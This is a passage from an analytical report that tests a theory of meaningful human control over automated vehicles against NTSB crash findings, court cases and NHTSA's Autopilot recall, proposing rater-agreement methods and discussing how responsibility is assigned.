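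Several raters should score every file independently. The analysis should first check how well they agree with each other, because if five people's scores for one manager range from 0 to 5, an average that matches the NTSB's view means little. Weighted kappa would suit the six-point scale, since it treats a difference between 2 and 3 as smaller than one between 0 and 5. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should classify the NTSB's findings by rules fixed in advance, which would prevent arguments like the one over the Williston cell.

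The test also needs a rival method. Another group of raters could receive the same files and a plain question, such as who could have prevented harm and what stopped them. If their answers match the investigators' findings as often as those of the raters using tracking and tracing, the theory may still be a good account of responsibility, but it adds nothing to the diagnosis of crashes. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

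### Near misses and ordinary drives

None of this helps much without cases that might pass. The best available near misses are the two earlier drives on which the Mountain View driver corrected the car, which was the same car as in the fatal crash, probably at the same place. Raters should give these drives a higher tracking score, because the driver and car together responded in time. His tracing scores should be about the same as on the day he died, though his score for understanding might be slightly lower on the first drive. If raters also score his sense of responsibility much higher on the drives he survived, outcome bias is a likely reason.

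Data on ordinary drives exist, at least at Ford, but are harder to obtain. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), one of Ford's data programmes records data from eligible cars once a second on certain mapped highways, including their speed and their alerts about hands and eyes. A separate module keeps a few seconds of detailed data on where the driver was looking, but only after an airbag event, automatic emergency braking or sudden braking by the driver. Detailed gaze data would therefore be available for some near misses but not for uneventful drives. The researchers would also need permission from Ford and the owners.

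Data from ordinary drives would show how informative a warning sign is. In one study that the NTSB cites, drivers using partial automation that required their hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. If warnings are that common, a low score based mainly on them would also apply to a huge number of trips that ended without a crash. That score could be correct, since the theory allows control to fail without a crash, but it would not help explain why a particular trip ended in one.

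A crash in Culver City, California, could test outcome bias more directly. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck, and its driver survived. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, he said he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with a hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel. Half of the raters could receive the real outcome and the other half a version in which he died, much as in the anaesthetics study. Any systematic difference between the two groups' scores for his understanding would measure outcome bias.

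### A crash without Autopilot

The NTSB did not attribute the fatal Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, on 17 April 2021 to automation at all, and the four worked cases include no such Tesla crash. The car left a residential road, hit a tree and caught fire, and both men inside died. As Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters, local police soon said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, and many people suspected Autopilot.

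That October, the NTSB (2021) announced that the driver's and passenger's seats were occupied at the time of the crash. Investigators later concluded that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact, according to Fortune (2023). They also found that Autopilot could not have worked on that street, because it had no lane lines. Shepardson and Jin add that the car's data showed no use of Autopilot during that period of ownership. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

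In this case, "deficient" is the expected verdict for the driver but not for company policy or automation design. If these three cells are added to the 12 and an assessor gets them all right, raw agreement rises only slightly, from 11 out of 12 (92 per cent) to 14 out of 15 (93 per cent), but kappa rises from 0 to 0.76. If the assessor writes "deficient" in every cell, agreement falls to 80 per cent and kappa stays at 0.

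That jump is also a reason to be suspicious of kappa. Spring is an easy case, because a rater only has to notice that the automation was off. A researcher could get an excellent kappa by adding a few crashes involving drunk drivers in ordinary cars, without learning whether the method can distinguish good automation from bad.

The Spring crash would be a harder test if half the raters used the early police account and half used the later evidence. The first group might well conclude that the car was driving itself with nobody able to intervene. That would not be a flaw in the theory, but it would show how much a verdict can depend on provisional facts, as the 2020 assessment's verdict did.

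### The BlueCruise crashes

Two fatal crashes in 2024 are a harder comparison, because the automation was on and the manufacturer had already adopted some of the safeguards that Autopilot lacked. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a partially automated system that allows hands-free driving on some roads. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, the Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Ford hit a stationary car at about 72 mph and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. The two Ford drivers had minor injuries.

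The NTSB published its final report on both crashes on 31 March 2026. It approved of Ford's decision to allow hands-free driving only on mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, since this does not rely on drivers to choose suitable roads. An assessor would probably give Ford a 4 for tracking the reason to operate hands-free only in suitable conditions, although the hands-on mode works on most roads with good lane markings. The assessor and the NTSB could then agree on something Ford did well. This would also be a proper test of the scoring, because a rater who lowers every score after a death would not give Ford the 4.

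The San Antonio crash would test whether raters score the driver-monitoring equipment or how well it works. BlueCruise has a camera that follows the driver's gaze, which should be better than sensing torque on the wheel. It gives a warning after the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds resets the timer. In the five seconds before impact, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds, and mostly looked at the navigation screen. The system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

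An assessor who gives credit for the camera would score the car highly for keeping the driver attentive, but one who asks whether the car would have behaved differently with an attentive driver would give it 0 or 1, which is also the Delray Beach car's score for this. The lower score is right under the tracking procedure, and the NTSB also found that the system did not effectively limit distraction.

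Comparing the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes would test whether a driver's misconduct affects how raters score the automation. Both crashes involved the same car model and BlueCruise version, but the Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Raters should therefore give the cars similar scores for responding to a stationary vehicle, and the drivers very different ones. If the Philadelphia car gets a better score because its driver seems much more blameworthy, the raters are not judging the automation separately from the driver.

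The NTSB's statements of probable cause do not fully pass this test. The San Antonio statement lists the system's inability to detect the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor, but the Philadelphia statement instead lists Ford's poor integration of speed limits with BlueCruise. Yet the Board found that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision warning and emergency braking could handle. Anyone classifying the NTSB's conclusions should therefore use all the findings, not only the statement of probable cause.

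The NTSB's reports also conflict on drivers' understanding of their systems. In 2017 the Board found that the Williston driver did not understand his system's limits. Its 2026 report states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either Ford crash, "nor was it a factor" in the Board's earlier investigations of partial automation. A low score for the Williston driver's understanding therefore agrees with the 2017 report but not with the 2026 one.

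The later view is also debatable for the Fords. Above 65 mph, their cruise control ignores any stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid braking for signs and bridges, but did not mention the limit in the owner's manual. A driver could know BlueCruise well from daily use and still be unaware of it. The Board reasoned that experience can make drivers disengage, which is plausible, but that doesn't mean they understood what the car would do.

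The San Antonio and Philadelphia records also help show what people could have done. In both cases, the driver of a car ahead of the Ford steered around the stopped vehicles moments earlier. The Philadelphia driver then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. An attentive person could evidently avoid the first collision, though not always safely. Raters should consider this before deciding what "able to intervene" means.

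Scoring a crash that is still under investigation would keep raters from copying the findings. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary information that may still change. Raters could score this crash now and deposit their scores with a third party, so that they could not adjust them later to fit whatever part automation turns out to have played. The final report would be due between mid-2027 and mid-2028 on the Board's usual schedule.

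### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory could object that this tests it against the wrong standard. Tracking and tracing identify who was, or could have been, in control and answerable, so an assessor can disagree with the NTSB's account of causes without either being wrong.

This is a fair reply to anyone who counts each disagreement as an error. Someone who wants to know whether a manager at Uber recognised her responsibility needs better evidence about the manager, not a matching phrase in a statement of probable cause. But if disagreement with the NTSB doesn't count against the theory, agreement can't support it either, and the 92 per cent would be irrelevant even if kappa were high.

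The reply does not cover some of the claims made by the theory's proponents, because these claims are about what happens on the road and could be false. Calvert and colleagues write that a gap in control "has every risk of resulting in a (potentially critical) accident", and that accidents can often be traced back to such gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm.

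They imply that, over many comparable drives, people should catch more of the automation's failures where tracking and tracing score high than where they score low, but they do not require the theory to reproduce any single finding of cause. Researchers could check for this difference in near misses and ordinary drives, without using the NTSB's conclusions. If they found none, the theory might still describe who ought to answer for a crash, but engineers would have little reason to use its scores to prevent one.

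## Other analyses of the crashes, and what courts and regulators decided

Others besides the NTSB have judged these crashes. Safety researchers have reanalysed the Tempe crash using other methods, and prosecutors, a jury and NHTSA have had to decide who should be held responsible when an automated vehicle kills someone.

### Macrae's reanalysis of Tempe

The fullest alternative analysis comes from Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, collected 48 documents about the Tempe crash: 18 from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled every relevant factor in each document, then compared and merged the labels until a smaller set of concepts could account for all of them. Social scientists call this constant comparative analysis. It produced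 24 patterns of failure, which Macrae groups under five sources of risk:

| Source of risk | Where it arises | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way parts of the system depend on each other | Misclassifying the pedestrian kept the software from predicting her path, which delayed any response |
| Organisational | Supervision, roles and rules | Uber cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one |
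| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | The vehicle relied on experimental software alone, with Volvo's braking system off |
| Epistemic | What people know and fail to learn | Staff reportedly took days to review near misses, including a test vehicle driving on the pavement |
| Cultural | Shared beliefs and pressures | Managers reportedly cared a great deal about the number of miles driven |

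The press reports add details that the NTSB did not cover. In the three weeks before the crash, the software reportedly disengaged once every one to three miles. In the month before it, a test vehicle was reportedly damaged almost every other day.

Reports cited by Macrae also suggest that Uber limited emergency braking for a reason other than the false alarms it described to the NTSB. According to these reports, the company introduced "rider-experience metrics" in November 2017 that allowed only one bad experience per ride, and its self-driving unit wanted to impress a new chief executive on a test drive. Engineers restricted emergency braking a few days after the metrics came out, though they justified this as a way to avoid surprising other road users. A smooth ride deserves far less weight against a pedestrian's life than preventing rear-end collisions does, so Uber's choice is harder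 to defend if a smooth ride was the main aim. The vehicle's tracking score stays low either way.

### A manager who gave a warning

One of the press reports is more relevant to tracing. A few days before the crash, an Uber manager reportedly advised, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". An experienced manager, apparently the same person, had also complained that the fleet was too large for the company to review everything that went wrong, and wanted more staff to see the records of safety incidents.

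The Tempe scores relied on the NTSB's evidence, which did not include this warning. On the same scale, a person who raised the alarm before the crash should score about 4 for responsibility. The manager's understanding is less certain, perhaps 2–4, because a general warning about incidents does not show knowledge of how the software treated a person with a bicycle. Adding this manager to the table changes both results, which were previously 2–3:

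```
cascade score  = min(5, 5, 3–4, 4) = 3–4
stricter score = min(5, 5, 2–4)    = 2–4
```

A score near 4 would be strange for this company because, according to the same reports, staff had no authority to halt testing when they saw a safety problem. The manager could therefore understand the danger, feel responsible for it and still be unable to stop the vehicles. Neither scoring rule reflects this, because the safety driver's presence at the controls is enough for a 5 on human involvement.

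Both the stricter rule and the original cascade have this flaw. Tracing is supposed to ensure that somebody can prevent harm, so an assessor should also score each person's authority to act and include it when taking that person's lowest score. The manager's result would then depend on what was done about the recommendation, which was evidently not enough to prevent the crash.

### What each method misses

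Macrae explains better than the control assessment why people who knew about a danger did so little. He links the pressure to accumulate miles to the decision to use one operator per vehicle, and the lack of safety specialists to the company's untested belief that one person could stay alert. Someone assessing tracing could give every manager at Uber a low score for responsibility without noticing that they were all under the same pressure. Macrae also concludes that a company should test no faster than it can learn from its tests, a practical lesson that the scores do not suggest.

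However, his categories of "governance gaps" and "competency limits" describe what Uber lacked, but not whether any individual there understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it. He treats the manager's warning as evidence of slow learning and poor data sharing. A tracing analysis would also need to establish who received the warning and what they did next.

The framework is also hard to test. Macrae calls it provisional because he built it from a single case. Many companies that develop new technology have ambitious deadlines and too few people to review incidents. Without similar studies of test programmes that had no fatal crash, we cannot tell which of the 24 patterns are warning signs and which are ordinary.

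*Models and methods for collision analysis* (Neville Stanton and colleagues, Safety Science, 2019) uses the Tempe crash to compare methods of accident analysis. The choice of method matters because analysts disagree about what counts as a cause. Those who use Nancy Leveson's approach, for example, treat safety as a problem of control at every level, from the regulator down to the machine, and look for controls that were missing or had failed without anyone knowing.

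An analyst following Leveson would probably notice that managers rarely watched the recordings from the camera in the Uber vehicle, so they got almost no feedback on whether the phone ban worked. This leads directly to a fix, such as automatic detection of inattention. Someone assessing tracing would ask what the managers believed about the operators they were not watching. The answer would do little to fix the vehicle, but it would help distinguish a manager who never thought about the problem from one who preferred not to look.

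### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure even though they had limited control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology instead, because people go on thinking it is sound.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct display of how much cooling water was in the steam generator, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. News coverage concentrated on human error. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians largely escaped blame because they could not see that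 the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which an operator seemed able to intervene.

The Tempe crash meets those conditions. Television stations repeatedly showed footage of the safety driver looking down and then gasping. Within about a week, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. This was long before investigators worked out why the software failed.

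The concept fits her case less well on the question of control, because she could brake or steer at any time and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. A clearer case would be an operator who watched the road conscientiously, reacted a second too late and still got most of the blame.

Some evidence suggests that an attentive operator might have reacted late. McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* describes an experiment in which Volvo told drivers that their automated car would not respond to emergencies and that they had to brake themselves. A third of the drivers braked promptly, a third waited to see what the car would do, and a third did not brake because they did not want to interfere. If operators in Tempe behaved like this, the NTSB was too optimistic about what an attentive one could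 have done. McDermid and Porter object to such supervisory jobs because "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. But a third of Volvo's drivers did brake promptly, and the safety driver in Tempe never got as far as hesitating over what she saw.

Elish also argues that blaming the operator protects the technology. This is only partly true of the Tempe crash, since the NTSB criticised Uber's software and management too. Her description fits the criminal courts' handling of the case better.

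### The criminal cases over Tempe

In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and did not publish their reasons. Phillip Morgan, a lawyer writing with McDermid and Porter, thought a case against the company had little chance from the outset. He pointed out that convicting a company over a death is notoriously difficult. In Britain, for example, it requires fault by senior management.

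Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges.

Under Arizona law, negligent homicide requires only that a person failed to perceive a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, while endangerment requires recklessness, meaning that the person knew about the risk and consciously disregarded it. Taken literally, the safety driver's guilty plea to endangerment was an admission that she understood the danger. For tracing, that would support the upper part of her range for understanding (2–4) and the lower part of her range for responsibility (1–2).

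But a plea is weak evidence of what someone believed. A person facing prison for homicide has good reason to accept probation on a different charge, whether or not its legal definition describes her state of mind. The plea also meant there was no trial, so no jury heard evidence about what Uber's managers knew or whether it was reasonable to give anyone her job.

The company is easier to hold liable under civil law. As Morgan explains, an employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the victim's family would not have needed to show that any engineer or manager was at fault. The media reported that Uber had settled with the family on undisclosed terms. This helps victims get compensation quickly, but it also means that a company can pay for a death without anyone establishing whether any person in it met the tracing condition.

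### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami considered Tesla's part in a fatal Autopilot crash that was not among the four worked cases. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

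In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. These figures come from *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that relays a report by the US site Electrek.

The jury's percentages measure something different from tracing scores. Shares of fault must add up to 100%, so a jury that assigns more fault to the driver must assign less to the company. Each person's tracing score is independent of the others, so the driver and Tesla's managers could all score 1 or all score 5. The 33% share also applies to Tesla as a company, while tracing scores apply to individual people.

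The punitive damages are more relevant. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which includes conscious disregard for other people's safety or indifference to it. This standard concerns the defendant's attitude before the crash, much as the responsibility part of tracing does. The jury evidently thought that Tesla had not taken the danger seriously enough. But indifference can mean ignoring a known risk or never caring enough to find out about it, and we can't tell which from the size of the award.

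Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs maintain that the jury heard enough evidence to find that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still undecided on 9 November 2026, the date of the second report.

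The two sides disagree about whether the driver misunderstood the system or knew its limits and took the risk. The same question makes the Williston driver hard to score. The jury's split fits either account, or a mixture of the two.

凤凰网科技 reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to the $43 million, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $129 million. A reduction on this ground would not show whether the jury was right about Tesla's conduct.

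### NHTSA's investigation and the 2023 recall

After the Williston crash, NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation without seeking a recall (AgriNews, 2023). It opened another in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, after linking foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak given how much Autopilot let them do, and that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

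By then Tesla had recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost every one it had built with Autopilot for the US market. It filed the recall on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, and described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

This was a change from 2017, when NHTSA found no defect because the car's braking system had performed as engineers expected. Elish describes a similar problem in aviation, where regulators can certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot and autopilot then fail together, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned. The 2017 finding left the Williston driver in roughly that position. In the 2023 recall, the defect was in how the car dealt with an inattentive driver, which is much closer to the theory's idea of a system that includes the driver.

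NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of Tesla's remedy, a software update. The last column below is this report's own comparison with the three worked Tesla cases.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Likely effect on the worked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers confused about which functions were on | An optional setting that turns off cruise control as well when the driver accidentally overrides the steering | None |
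| Drivers could use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Little, because the trucks in Florida came from the side |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Possibly some in Delray Beach, where Autosteer had been on for 9.9 seconds |
| Drivers stopped paying attention during a trip | A one-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements | Possibly some in Williston, if the driver's seven warnings had counted towards a suspension |
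| Alerts were too small | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | None, because the only Model 3 showed no alert before its crash |

The update did not restrict Autopilot to roads without cross-traffic, a limit the NTSB had wanted since 2017. Stricter checks near traffic lights might have helped in the Benavides crash, but only if they had made the driver look up in time.

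NHTSA doubted that the update was enough, and on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, it opened a review, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had found 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip on a slippery road, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled Autosteer while cruise control stayed on.

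Twenty crashes among about two million cars do not show that the remedy failed unless we know how many would have happened without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow that comparison. NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence, because with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The setting meant to reduce confusion was also off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving.

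According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of the recalled cars. That figure does not measure whether the update works. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its review as of late 2026.

### Liability and responsibility beforehand

None of these outcomes changes what anyone recognised before the crashes, and a decision not to prosecute someone does not show that they took responsibility. An assessor should therefore use legal cases mainly for evidence. Internal emails and sworn testimony from a trial could show what a particular engineer knew and argued for, which the NTSB's reports rarely do.

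The outcomes do matter for later crashes, however. After the 2017 NTSB report, people at Tesla could still have thought that driver inattention was limited to a few careless customers. After the recall, the company had told a regulator in writing that its controls might not prevent misuse. If a similar crash happened in 2026, a manager responsible for Autopilot could hardly claim not to have known about the problem, so a score below 4 for understanding would need some explanation.

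In 2024, NHTSA sent a letter to Tesla's director of field quality asking how Tesla had decided to file the recall and why it had left certain updates out. Whoever prepared the answers had to think about how drivers misuse the system, so they belong on the tracing list for any later crash. An engineer in another department may never have seen the letter.

Understanding misuse is easier than accepting responsibility for it. A company can know exactly how its customers misuse a product and still blame them for the resulting deaths. Tesla's argument on appeal is consistent with that attitude, but lawyers choose arguments to win cases, so it is poor evidence of what the company's engineers think. A costly change that nobody had ordered, such as limiting where Autopilot works, would be better evidence.

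One dispute in the Benavides appeal is whether liability encourages such changes. An association of plaintiffs' attorneys argues that it gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A manufacturers' association replies that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The recall weakens the manufacturers' argument, because Tesla's own filing treated the failure to prevent misuse as a defect in the car.

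A more serious worry is that fear of liability discourages people from writing down what they know. Macrae notes that aviation keeps the two processes apart, so nobody can use data shared for safety to punish the people who supplied it. A similar rule for carmakers might encourage engineers to report dangers earlier and leave better records of who understood what. It could also make it harder for a family like Benavides's to prove in court that a company knew about a danger.
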